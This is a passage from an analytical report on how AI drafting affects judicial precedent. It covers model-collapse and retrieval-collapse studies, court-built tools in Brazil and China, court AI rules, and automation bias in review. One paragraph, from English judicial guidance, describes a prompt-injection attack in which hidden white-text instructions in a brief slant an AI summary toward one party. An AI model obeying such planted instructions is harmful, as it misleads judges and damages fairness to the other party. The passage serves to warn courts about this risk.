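which never exceeds about $1.65E_1$. In round 10, the newest batch is only a tenth of the pile, so its noise has little effect. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original with replacement and at most 1.55 times with accumulation.

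Keeping a little human text in the training data may be enough to change the outcome. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing all real data with synthetic data leads to collapse, and that retaining even 1% real data changes this result. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes research in which regularly adding new human data prevented collapse.

Gerstgrasser's group also trained image models on photographs of faces, and later models stopped generating details such as glasses even though the original photographs stayed in the training data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a growing amount of synthetic text still performs worse than one trained only on real text.

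Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "collapse." Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, from any increase in error to a total loss of variety. They forecast that catastrophic failure is unlikely but that models will lose some rare material, and they can't say how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on the children's-story experiments, so they are not neutral, but the forecast fits the results.

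If AI-drafted rulings are added to the human ones rather than replacing them, the 5% doctrine would probably fade without vanishing. If 50 of 1,000 human rulings follow it and AI-drafted rulings never do, its share falls to 2.5% after 1,000 AI-drafted rulings and to 0.5% after 9,000. If human judges instead keep writing half of all new rulings and their views don't change, its share never drops below 2.5%. A lawyer could still find all 50 original rulings by searching for the doctrine by name, but one who asked a chatbot for the general rule might never learn that the doctrine exists.

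Retraining may also matter less than how closely judges follow a tool's suggestions. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this for writing style. Each writer ends up with a blend of personal preference $r_i$ and the model's habit $q$:

$$p_i = (1-\lambda)r_i + \lambda q$$

where $\lambda$ is the pressure to conform. Suppose one judge would naturally use a stock phrase in 10% of opinions and another in 50%, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. If the tool uses the phrase 90% of the time and never changes, the judges end up at 58% and 74%. If its developer keeps retraining it on the judges' own opinions, it settles at their average of 30%, and they end up at 22% and 38%. The gap between the judges shrinks from 40 points to 16 either way. Retraining changes only the level they converge toward, and here it moves the tool closer to the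 judges. This is a mathematical result about wording, with simulations but no human subjects, and it may not hold for legal reasoning.

### When a model retrieves its own writing

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found that retrieval is not safer than training, even though it leaves the underlying model unchanged. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from search results.) Druck and Smith work at Graphite, a marketing company, and they tested questions that marketers care about, such as who the best Twitch streamers are.

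For each question, they gave a model web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI search had cited and asked it for ten answers. They then had the model expand one or more of those answers into an online article, put the articles among the sources, and asked again. In one version, the articles replaced every source in each round, and in another, one article replaced one source per round. In the most realistic version, new articles joined a growing pool that included the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages.

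They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. For general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, they counted it as collapsed when every pair of answers they checked said essentially the same thing. The table shows the share of collapsed questions at the start and end, using the version of GPT-5.2 that ran ChatGPT at the time.

| Version | Questions that compare named things | General questions |
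|---|---|---|
| Replace every source | 3.0% → 88.1% | 29.8% → 91.2% |
| Replace one source per round | 3.0% → 88.1% | 21.1% → 94.7% |
| Add to a pool and search it | 2.0% → 77.2% | 31.6% → 75.4% |

Across all 1,528 runs, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse, up from about 8% before the model saw any of its own writing. When Druck and Smith added none of the model's articles, answers varied only as much as expected from chance.

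Surprisingly, 22.8% of the questions comparing named things had collapsed after a single article replaced a single source, compared with 28.7% when the articles replaced every source. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4%, and human-written pages 7.4%. Its own articles answered the question more directly, but when Druck and Smith compared only sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model still cited its own articles 2.9 times as often as the others.

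Even the most prominent answers sometimes disappeared. Asked for the best video games of all time, the model named *Half-Life* in all ten of its initial answers but in none by the tenth round. Overall, 7% to 10% of the items that appeared in every initial answer were gone by the end.

A lawyer's request for cases that excuse a late filing resembles these questions because the answer is a list of named things, and several lists could be correct. If the result carried over, a research tool that kept retrieving rulings drafted with the same model would narrow its answers to a few cases and could drop a leading one by accident. Where the law is settled, a lawyer wants identical answers, and Druck and Smith left out factual questions for the same reason.

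The experiment's design makes collapse easier than it would be in a legal database. The pool began with a handful of pages, no new human writing was added, and the articles answered the same question the model was asked again in the next round. A legal database may hold thousands of rulings on a common point, and courts issue new opinions every day. Each ruling also answers a dispute with its own facts, and lawyers and a judge have usually changed the draft.

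Keeping old rulings in a growing database offers less protection than it seems to, however, because a model reads only the passages that the search returns. However large the database is, the search can keep returning the same few rulings. In the simulations, the search tool also returned the model's own articles more often than chance would predict, perhaps because their wording was closer to the question.

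It is also unclear whether a model would favor a ruling drafted by a different company's model. Pages written by other models had almost no advantage over human-written ones, which suggests that the bias depends on the model recognizing its own content or style. If so, the risk would be greater in a court system where everyone used the same model than in one with competing drafting tools.

The experiments described here used Wikipedia text, children's stories, photographs and consumer questions. The example closest to law, an assistant trained on regulatory text in *The Deterministic Horizon*, is hypothetical. Applying any of these results to court rulings is therefore an inference, but testing it would be fairly cheap. Druck and Smith say each question often costs $5 or more, so a test using a hundred legal questions, with real opinions as the starting sources, might cost $500 to $1,000,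 plus a lawyer's time to judge the answers.

### Two arguments about frozen law

In *AI Cannibalism and the Law* (Colorado Technology Law Journal, 2024), Cyphert, Perl and Tu predict that models trained on their own output will invent more cases and amplify existing biases. They also expect the law to stagnate. A lawyer who asks a model for arguments gets ones that already exist, so fewer lawyers propose new ones. If the model has learned from too much AI-written text, they write, the law could become "static and frozen in one moment in time." They expect this to push courts toward formalism, the view that a case has a correct answer as a math problem does.

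They acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from a study of image models. Those models degraded when they learned from a fixed set of real pictures plus new synthetic ones each round, but they held up much longer when new real pictures were also added. Small amounts of synthetic data improved them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in one of these tests the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. One group of researchers called that result collapse, and another took the same graph as evidence against collapse.

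The image study therefore offers some reason for optimism about the law, because courts constantly receive new disputes. But a new dispute can add new facts to the training data without adding new reasoning, as when a model drafts a ruling on a drone accident using its usual paragraph on negligence.

Cyphert and colleagues say that over-reliance on AI could hold back the law even if developers solved the training problem, so stagnation doesn't depend on the feedback loop. Formalism doesn't depend on it either, since GPT-4o was already stricter than human judges after learning mostly from text that people wrote. The loop could make both problems worse, but a court that wanted to address them would do better to start with how lawyers and judges use the tools.

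Lawyers also push strongly in the other direction. A lawyer whose client loses under the current rule has reason to attack it, and can ask a model for ten ways to do so. Re predicted in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) that AI would make judicial writing easier to produce and often "zestier, more diverse, and less deliberative." A judge who now denies a motion in one line might give reasons if a model drafted them. That would put more reasoning on record, but it would add variety only if judges steered the drafts in different directions. Re's essay and the Colorado article are both forecasts, and neither includes measurements of actual rulings.

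In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro argues that a model can't interpret a statute, however accurate it becomes, because it manipulates symbols without access to what they mean. The target is originalism, the theory that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when lawmakers adopted it. Catanzaro reasons that if meaning is just a fact about past usage, originalists have no good reason to refuse a machine that measures usage. Catanzaro adds that AI-written text will fill the data that future models learn from, and that the resulting damage "eliminates marginal claims first," including claims on which life and liberty depend.

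The philosophical part doesn't depend on feedback, and no experiment on training data could settle it. The prediction about marginal claims is testable, and it fits both the mathematics of sampling and the disappearance of *présidentes*. But a claim that is rare in rulings is not necessarily weak in law. One Supreme Court decision outweighs a thousand trial orders, and later opinions will quote it many times. The claims most at risk are those few courts have accepted and no high court has decided, such as a new theory about prison conditions that two trial judges have adopted.

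The pollution argument also fits originalism poorly. A judge who wants to know what a word meant in 1791 needs texts from around 1791, and nobody can pass off AI-written text as being from that period if archivists keep reliable dates. The argument applies better to a judge who asks what "landscaping" means today, because some of today's ordinary writing is AI-generated.

### What protects case law, and where the protection runs out

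The law's main advantage over the open web is that nearly every opinion is dated, and an opinion from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly human work. A developer who fears model collapse can keep those opinions in the training set and give them extra weight without an AI detector. A search tool can do the same, or it can include some older rulings in its top ten results.

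Older rulings contain more outdated law. A legislature may have repealed the statute they apply, or a higher court may have overruled them, so a developer who gives older rulings more weight also has to check what happened to each one afterward. Citators already contain much of that information, and the companies that own the best ones also sell legal AI tools.

Human review is a weaker protection. Unlike most web pages, every ruling has been signed by a judge, which should remove some errors. But judges also signed the orders in California, Georgia, New Jersey and Mississippi, despite their errors. Even a judge who reviews a draft carefully is checking whether it is right, not how many other recent rulings rely on the same case. Review can therefore reduce false citations in the data without preserving variety.

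Neither protection helps much with new law, such as Mississippi's House Bill 1193. If someone had asked a tool how courts had read the statute when Wingate issued his injunction in August 2025, it would have found little except his own orders. The first of those orders came from an AI-assisted draft and misquoted the law. A developer who gave extra weight to opinions from before 2022 would have had none on this statute.

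## Brazil and China: drafting tools shared across a court system

In the American cases, a clerk, an intern or a lawyer chose the AI tool, often without the judge's knowledge. Courts in Brazil and China now build their own drafting tools and supply them to whole groups of judges. A court that supplies the tool can test it and log its use, but it gives up the variety of competing products.

### Brazil's caseload and its tools

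Brazil's 91 courts had about 83.8 million open cases in 2023, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). The average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. A judge who spent a full eight-hour day on rulings would have 56 minutes for each. Ferrari is a federal judge who helped draft the country's AI rules, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

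Nearly all new Brazilian cases are electronic, and a national repository holds data on more than 337 million proceedings. Courts have used such records to build their own software:

| Tool | Court | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| VICTOR | Supreme Court | Flags appeals that may raise one of 28 recurring constitutional issues |
| Athos | Superior Court of Justice | Groups appeals that raise the same legal question |
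| MARIA | Supreme Court | Drafts summaries and headnotes for opinions |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Helps prepare draft rulings and assess cases |
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro state court | Drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings |
| ChatJT | Labor courts | Helps judges write rulings that match existing precedent |

VICTOR and Athos sort cases, while the other four produce text. Many judges also use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through personal subscriptions.

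### The ChatGPT ruling and Resolution 615

In November 2023, a ruling drafted with ChatGPT caused a scandal in Brazil. A federal judge in the state of Acre had signed the decision, which relied on invented precedents of the Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for nonconstitutional matters. The losing lawyer discovered the fabrication, and the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees every Brazilian court except the Supreme Court, opened an inquiry. The judge cited the workload and said a staff member had made a simple mistake, much as Neals and Wingate blamed an intern and a clerk two years later. The regional court's oversight office warned judges not to search for precedents with AI tools the judiciary had not approved.

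By the end of that year, the CNJ had set up a working group on generative AI. Ferrari and colleagues trace the group to the spread of such tools among judges, so the Acre ruling was at most one reason for it. The group's work led to the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which binds the courts the CNJ supervises.

Resolution 615 bans some uses outright, including tools whose output a person cannot review or change and tools that predict crime from someone's personality. It puts the rest into two risk classes. High-risk tools weigh evidence, decide whether facts amount to a crime, or reach conclusions about how a law or precedent applies to particular facts. Low-risk tools do things like transcribing hearings, summarizing documents and finding relevant precedents. Drafting text for a ruling is also low-risk if the judge gives the instructions and completes the final version.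 (Ferrari and colleagues mention a medium class too, but the resolution's annex has only these two.)

The boundary between low-risk and high-risk tools is weakest in drafting, where it matters most for precedent. A tool might find a binding precedent on late rent and draft a paragraph applying it to a tenant's case. Both tasks can count as low-risk. But if the judge accepts the paragraph unchanged, the tool has in effect decided how the precedent applies, which is a high-risk task. Only high-risk tools need regular audits and a published assessment of their effects on people's rights. Each court classifies its own tools, though a national committee can overrule it.

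Judges are not allowed to let a model decide a case, and they remain fully responsible for every ruling. The software must let them see what a draft is based on and edit the draft. But the resolution does not require them to open each cited case, and a judge who has to finish 8.6 rulings a day might not do so.

Brazil's record-keeping rules are stronger. A judge can choose whether to mention AI in a ruling, so the losing party may not know that a model wrote the reasons. But the court's internal system must automatically record that the judge used AI, so a court that finds an error in its tool can identify the rulings that need checking. Nobody could easily have done that in the American cases. Courts must also report harmful AI incidents to the national committee within 72 hours, though the deadline starts only once someone has identified the problem.

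Resolution 615 addresses the last step of the loop by requiring courts to keep a copy of the data behind each significant version of a model they develop, normally for at least a year after replacing it. An auditor could look for a faulty ruling in that data. Nothing requires courts to separate AI-drafted rulings from the rest, though the usage log would make that possible. The resolution also discourages a court from building a tool when another court already has an equivalent one. This saves public money, but more judges will share the same errors.

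### Software that matches cases to binding precedents

By 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court had issued 58 binding statements of law. It can issue one only where courts disagree and the disagreement is producing many similar lawsuits. A party can complain directly to the Supreme Court if a judge ignores or misapplies one.

The Code of Civil Procedure also requires judges to explain how they use precedent. A judge who relies on a precedent must show that the case fits it, and a judge who declines to follow one that a party has cited must show why the case is different or the precedent outdated. When judges wrote these explanations themselves, the writing was some evidence that they had compared the case with the precedent. A model can now write a convincing explanation in seconds, whether or not the case fits.

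Applying a precedent is often harder than finding it. Tinarrage and colleagues describe Binding Precedent 11, which allows police to use handcuffs only when they anticipate some risk. Software can readily recognize that a case is about handcuffs, but whether the officers had reason to expect trouble depends on the evidence. Binding Precedent 26 leaves even more to the judge because it allows, but does not require, an expert examination before a prisoner convicted of a serious crime moves to a less restrictive regime. A tool trained on rulings in which judges usually ordered the examination would probably suggest it every time, and the examination would start to function as a requirement.

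The best figures on the benefits of matching concern Athos, which contributed to 40% of the recurring legal questions that the Superior Court of Justice formally recognized in 2020 and 2021. By mid-2021, lower courts had disposed of more than 350,000 cases without sending them up. The federal government's lawyers filed 11.2% fewer appeals to that court than a year earlier and withdrew over 1,400. Ferrari and colleagues take these figures from a University of Brasília study of Athos. Settling a question once can prevent a lot of litigation, but the figures don't isolate what the software added. A binding answer would discourage appeals even if a clerk had found the cases by hand, and comparing two pandemic years is a weak test.

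### Like judgments in like cases

Chinese courts officially aim to decide like cases alike. China is a civil-law country, but its Supreme People's Court issues interpretations of statutes and publishes "guiding cases," which judges are supposed to follow in similar disputes.

Since 2020, rules from China's Supreme People's Court have required judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when no clear or uniform rule exists, when a senior judge asks for a search, or when the case is going to the court's adjudication committee, a panel of senior judges. Judges look first at guiding cases, then at the Supreme People's Court's other decisions, and then at decisions of the courts above them and of their own court. If a party cites a guiding case, the judge has to respond to it in the judgment. Ordinary judgments are only for reference, so Ferrari and colleagues go too far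 in describing the system as making earlier cases binding.

In 2024 China's Supreme People's Court opened a library of selected cases and told judges to search it when they decide a case. The library has more than 5,300 cases, according to the court's 2026 work report. Chinese courts closed 36.2 million cases in 2025, or roughly 6,800 for each case in the library. Because the court reviews every entry, the library is somewhat better protected against AI errors than a database of all judgments. But a mistake in one entry could influence thousands of rulings.

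*AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) cites a 2023 report that over 97% of Chinese courts used systems that automatically suggest similar cases and 91% used tools that recommend criminal sentences. The report's figure for generative AI was 98%, which seems too high for 2023 unless it includes older software that fills in templates.

The Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, Faxin, in November 2024. Its training data include the case library and China Judgments Online, a public database of almost 160 million decisions. The database is incomplete, since courts published about 11 million judgments in 2025, less than a third of the number of cases they closed. Some of the gap is legitimate because courts keep certain kinds of cases private, but a model trained only on published rulings will miss whatever is distinctive about the unpublished ones.

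Nobody outside the court seems to know how accurate Faxin is. Sprick notes that on a Chinese legal benchmark, other models did well at predicting criminal sentences but much worse at citing or applying specific articles of law. Newer models have probably improved, but citing the right law matters most for a shared drafting tool.

### Shenzhen's drafting system

The intermediate court in Shenzhen launched its AI system in June 2024. It covers 85 steps, from accepting a lawsuit to writing the judgment. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* describes how the system analyzes the facts, identifies disputed issues, finds similar judgments and flags points to raise at the hearing. In one loan case, the system detected inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates, and the judge resolved the long-running dispute in one hearing.

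To draft a judgment, the judge first decides who wins, the model writes reasons for that result, and the judge revises them. Liu and Li (2024) studied this arrangement in *How do judges use large language models?* and expect it to last, because judges will remain accountable however good the models become. It keeps the decision with a person, but judges sometimes change their minds when they discover, while writing an opinion, that the argument doesn't work. They may miss such problems when a model can write plausible reasons for either side.

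Liu and Li therefore suggest that the system may amplify errors by reinforcing what the judge already believed. They tested this in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence. The danger is plausible but unproven, and the experiment is worth repeating with current models, which write more persuasively.

### Speed, appeals and consistency

Nearly all of Shenzhen's performance figures come from the court itself or from state media. According to Newsgd, preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes. Shenzhen's courts closed 87,000 civil and commercial cases between July and September 2024, 31% more than a year earlier. Cases closed per judge rose 48.5%, from 33 a month to 49. If both figures are right, the per-judge figure is based on about 12% fewer judges than the year before, so the 31% is a better guide to the growth in output.

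The increase continued in 2025. The court reported an average of 744 cases per judge, 249 more than in 2024 (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). But Newsgd had earlier put the usual load at nearly 600 cases per judge, which would make the increase about 24%, not 50%. The two figures may count different kinds of cases. Comparing the two years is also difficult because in 2025 Chinese courts began to register some disputes before mediation instead of after it. The Supreme People's Court excluded these cases from its national comparison, and a local figure that included them would overstate the growth.

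A 2025 fact sheet from Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat reports that by March 2025 the system had helped draft 160,000 judgments, the average case took 38 fewer days, and the appeal rate had fallen by 24%. It gives no starting figures and does not identify who measured the changes.

The fall in Shenzhen's appeals is the best available evidence of better rulings, but it is weak because appeals were also falling nationally. Feng (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua that 2.88% of first-instance rulings in a group of 6.5 million civil and commercial cases were appealed in 2025, a drop of 19.5% from the year before. The periods and cases differ from Shenzhen's, but the comparison suggests that much of the city's improvement might have happened anyway.

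A lower appeal rate is also ambiguous, because litigants may be more satisfied or may see less point in appealing. In Shenzhen, the court that built the drafting system also hears appeals from the city's district courts, so someone appealing a district court ruling would be asking judges who use the same software to find fault with its draft.

None of these figures measures consistency. To measure it, researchers would need to compare how much awards varied in similar disputes before and after June 2024. Nobody seems to have published such a study of Shenzhen. The Supreme People's Court reports that regions testing its new national case platform have lower appeal rates than the country as a whole, but it gives no numbers and does not say whether their rates were already lower. Ferrari and colleagues cite research on an older system, Shanghai's "System 206," which was supposed to make criminal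 cases more consistent. That research found that the system's benefits were uneven and that courts used it mostly for simple, common cases.

### One error in many judgments

Suppose Shenzhen's system misread a rule on loan interest that matters in 2% of cases. Across 160,000 judgments, it would produce 3,200 drafts with the same mistake. If judges caught nine out of ten, 320 faulty judgments would remain. A judge searching for similar cases could then find dozens of them, all in agreement, and would have good reason to think the law was settled.

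This example is hypothetical, and no source describes a court-built tool in either country spreading an error this way. The Acre ruling came from ChatGPT, not from a court's own system. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders usually can't tell which judgments a model drafted.

Judges in China may also have reasons to accept a suggestion they doubt. Ferrari and colleagues report, from an unpublished manuscript, that Faxin alerts supervisors when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that records of these differences are used in the judge's performance review. They add that in some settings judges must explain in writing why they disagree with an AI ruling. If this is accurate, the system punishes disagreement even when the judge is right. An alert could still be useful if a supervisor read both versions without knowing which was the judge's.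 Sprick points to a subtler pressure, that judges facing politically sensitive cases may be glad to share responsibility with a machine.

China's leading judges insist that the tools only assist. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, warned in March that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness. In May, the Shenzhen court and its research partners issued guidelines on AI agents. The Chinese text, which Liu drafted with one other person, warns that core judicial powers could be "hollowed out."

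*Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, an English summary by the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, lists four prohibitions. Courts may not delegate decisions to agents, use components that have not passed security review, bypass safety controls, or train or run agents on data that has not been cleaned, anonymized and reviewed for compliance. The data rule protects privacy, but it would not keep one model's mistakes out of the next. A signed judgment that applies the wrong interest rule could pass all three data checks. Shenzhen's system has already assisted with more than 600,000 cases.

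## Court rules on AI use and the step of the loop each one guards

Outside Brazil and China, judges mostly pick their own AI tools, and courts try to govern what they do with them. The main rules differ in whom they cover and in whether anyone has to obey them:

| Rule | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance (July 2025) | Federal judges and their staff | Advice |
| California rule 10.430 (September 2025) | Court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases | Mandatory |
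| California standard 10.80 (September 2025) | Judges deciding cases | Advice |
| England and Wales guidance (October 2025) | Judges, clerks and support staff | Advice |
| Kerala High Court policy (July 2025) | Trial judges and staff in the Indian state of Kerala | Mandatory, with disciplinary penalties |
| Colombian ruling T-323 (August 2024) and guidelines (December 2024) | Judges throughout Colombia | Guidelines that the Constitutional Court called for |
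| EU AI Act | Makers of AI systems and the courts that use them | Binding law, but not yet in effect for judges' tools |

The US federal guidance is the hardest to assess because the judiciary has never released it. The fullest account is a letter to Senator Grassley from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), which calls the guidance a set of "temporary guideposts." Nothing has replaced those guideposts. In September 2026 Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said the group had prepared 30 recommendations and might add more within a year, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua, relaying a Reuters story. "There are no standards right now," Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas said in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. That is an exaggeration, but federal judges are free to ignore the guidance, and litigants can't tell whether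 they have.

### Who may write the draft

Kerala has the strictest rule. It bars judges from using AI to reach a finding, an order or a judgment "under any circumstances," and allows only approved tools for approved tasks.

The other rules separate deciding from writing. The US task force advised judges not to delegate "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases, and to use "extreme caution" on novel legal questions. In October 2026, England's lead AI judge issued a position statement that prohibits using AI to determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's earlier advice to English judges, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), also lists legal research and legal analysis as tasks "not recommended" for AI.

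Colombia's Constitutional Court made the same distinction in a real case. In 2023, a judge in Cartagena quoted ChatGPT's answers in a ruling on whether an autistic child's family had to pay fees for his treatment. In T-323, the Constitutional Court found no violation of due process because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the chatbot.

Some American judges have adopted that order of work on their own. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that early adopters told interviewers they had tried drafting opinions with AI, though only after deciding the case themselves. This is a sensible rule, but it protects the result better than the reasoning. Precedent consists mostly of reasoning, so when a judge has a model explain a decision, the model writes the part that later courts will read.

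The EU AI Act has a similar weakness. It classes as high-risk any system meant to help a judge in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to a case. But it exempts a system that poses no significant risk and only improves the result of a finished human task. The maker of a drafting tool could argue that the tool qualifies because it only writes up a decision already made. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

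The rules above do not cover proposed orders that lawyers draft with AI. California's standard, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), applies to "a judicial officer using generative AI," so it does not cover a commissioner who signs a lawyer's AI-written draft without using AI. The *Torres Campos* court partly filled this gap by stressing that judges who never use AI must still check the citations in lawyers' drafts. In Santa Clara County Superior Court, as in Fulton County, anyone who submits AI-generated material certifies that it is accurate.

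### Bans and unwritten rules in chambers

Many of the rules that clerks and interns actually work under come from their own judge. Jaitley and colleagues asked federal judges about this in their survey, and 108 answered:

| Policy for people working in chambers | Judges |
|---|---|
| AI permitted and encouraged | 8 |
| AI permitted | 28 |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 19 |
| Formally prohibited | 22 |
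| No official policy | 26 |
| Nobody works in chambers | 5 |

The 26 judges without an official policy are 24.1% of the total. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 33%. Bankruptcy judges were the least likely to formally prohibit AI, at 6.7%, compared with about 26% of district and magistrate judges.

The judges' comments are more informative than the labels. One judge with "no official policy" does not let staff use AI to draft court documents or analyze the law, which is stricter than some judges who reported a ban. One judge who prohibits AI lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw. A judge who permits AI treats citing a hallucinated case as "a terminable offense." So the survey probably overstates how many chambers have no rules. But a new intern may never hear about an unwritten rule, which is what Neals had when his intern used ChatGPT.

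Critics of bans argue that they give clerks who use AI a reason to hide it, so the judge reviews the draft without knowing that it needs a different kind of check. The conduct of Neals's intern fits this argument, but it is only one case, and nobody can count the interns who obeyed. A written ban does give a judge clear grounds for discipline. The stronger argument against bans is that they are hard to define, because Westlaw and Lexis now build AI into the research tools that every clerk needs. A judge who prohibits "AI" has to explain which features of those tools a clerk may use.

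CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* notes that the policy covers personal devices as well as court-owned ones when judges and staff use them for official work, so it applies even to use that might otherwise stay hidden. By contrast, Judge Nichole Patton told Law360 that "we have no clue" whether any judges in Chicago's main trial court were using AI.

California's rule makers considered a statewide ban on generative AI in courts but decided against it, partly because the technology changes so fast, Missoula Current reports. Instead, they required any court that doesn't prohibit generative AI to adopt a written policy by December 15, 2025. Sawicki (2026) found in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* that most of the state's 58 trial courts have chosen to allow it. California courts, unlike federal courts, can therefore no longer have "no official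 policy," at least for court staff.

### Checking before the signature

All of these rules call for a person to check the model's output, but they are vague about how. Under the California standard, a judge "should take reasonable steps" to verify AI material, including material that others prepared. The federal guidance recommends that users "review and independently verify all AI-generated content." English judges "must always read the underlying documents." Kerala requires judges to verify every AI result, including citations, and courts to record each use and how the result was verified.

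A busy judge could satisfy most of these rules by reading the draft carefully and finding nothing odd. Such a reading would not have caught *Cousins*, because a reader has no reason to doubt a believable citation.

Chambers rules tend to be more useful than a requirement to take "reasonable steps" because they name specific actions. Wingate's staff print every cited case, and a second clerk reviews each draft. Rodriguez's staff must get his approval for any new tool, run AI-assisted work through Microsoft Word's editing features, and check all of it in Westlaw or Lexis, according to Bloomberg Government. A judge can ask to see the printouts, while "reasonable steps" produce no record to check. Someone still has to read the printouts to catch a misdescribed case.

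The English guidance also warns about a risk that none of the American incidents involved. A lawyer or litigant can hide instructions in a document as "white text," which a person can't see but a model can read. A judge who asks an AI tool to summarize such a brief might get a summary slanted toward the party that filed it. Citation checks would not reveal this, so the advice to read the underlying documents is especially important here.

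### Does review weaken as drafts improve?

The most serious objection to relying on human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty drafts will probably read the next one less closely.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain a false citation and reviewers catch 90 of them. Judges then sign 10 faulty rulings. Now suppose a better model makes the error in only 20 drafts, but reviewers relax and catch only 8. Judges then sign 12. In this example, the better model reduces the number of faulty rulings only if reviewers catch more than 10 of the 20 errors.

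There is little evidence from law on whether people relax that much. Liu and Li's experiment with Chinese judges had mixed results. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's assessment of arrested people before deciding on bail. Seeing it made little difference to the judge's decisions, which is some evidence that judges don't simply defer. But a finished draft is harder to ignore than a bail score, because a judge who rejects the draft has to write another.

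Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to drafting by randomly assigning law students to do legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview turned in more invented material than those who worked without AI, so their review did not remove all of the model's errors. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves sources from a legal database, turned in about as much invented material as those without AI. These results may not hold for judges or newer models.

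The closest test of whether better tools make reviewers worse comes from hiring. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess résumés with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. The effect might be weaker among judges, who sign their decisions and can be publicly reversed, or stronger, because a judge with thousands of open cases has more reason to hurry than a recruiter in an experiment.

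Nobody seems to have run the experiment courts most need, which is to give judges AI drafts with planted errors and count how many they catch. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure, judiciary-controlled environment for testing the most capable models, and this experiment would fit well there. Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert, which is why airport security software already inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A court could use copies of old drafts so that nobody could sign a test draft by accident.

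The EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of this bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, however, since most people who skim a draft after reviewing fifty others know they are skimming.

### The case for supervised use

Judges who favor AI tend to begin their argument with the problem of delay. Rodriguez, who also coauthored the federal survey, timed himself writing a 130-page ruling on the facts and law in the usual way. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from public filings. He concluded that the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten.

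A rule that prevents a few bad citations but delays every large case by eight months may do more harm than good, because people are left waiting to learn whether they have won. England's second most senior judge made a similar argument in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), predicting that AI will deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost. People without lawyers may gain most from AI. They brought 49% of the Ninth Circuit's appeals last year, often with handwritten filings, which Thomas says the court now uses AI to turn into readable text.

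On safety, the advocates also argue that a clerk who uses AI openly can tell the judge which paragraphs came from a model, so the judge knows which ones to check. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that clerks in a chambers that discourages AI still use it to check lawyers' briefs. Because people working without AI also make mistakes, the advocates say a supervised model should be compared with an overworked clerk rather than a perfect one.

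Rodriguez's experiment supports less than that. He had already decided the case and knew the record, which makes a draft much quicker to check. He estimated the two months rather than measuring it, and the part AI drafted covered the facts. An error in a finding of fact mostly harms the parties, while an error about the law can spread to later cases. Schlegel writes in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that a lawyer's misuse of AI usually stops mattering when the case ends, but "a judge's ruling becomes law."

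Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, and Rodriguez helped found a group where judges trade advice about AI. Schlegel would let AI help with citation checks, formatting and editing but never supply the reasoning. For precedent, reasoning seems the right place to be strict. A court could let a model draft the chronology of a contract dispute and still require a person to write the paragraph that interprets a new statute. The ten-month delays would shrink, and a person would still write the text most likely to be cited.

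### What judges have to disclose

Colombia requires the most disclosure. In T-323, the Constitutional Court told judges to make clear which AI they used, how much they relied on it, and where its output appears in the ruling. The EU AI Act will require courts to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

The English and American rules are much weaker. English judges "are not generally obliged" to describe their preparatory work. The federal guidance recommends considering whether to disclose AI use, and California's standard does the same for judges deciding cases. California's mandatory rule requires a label only if a work the court provides to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs," so a ten-page AI-generated notice needs no label if a staff member rewrites one sentence.

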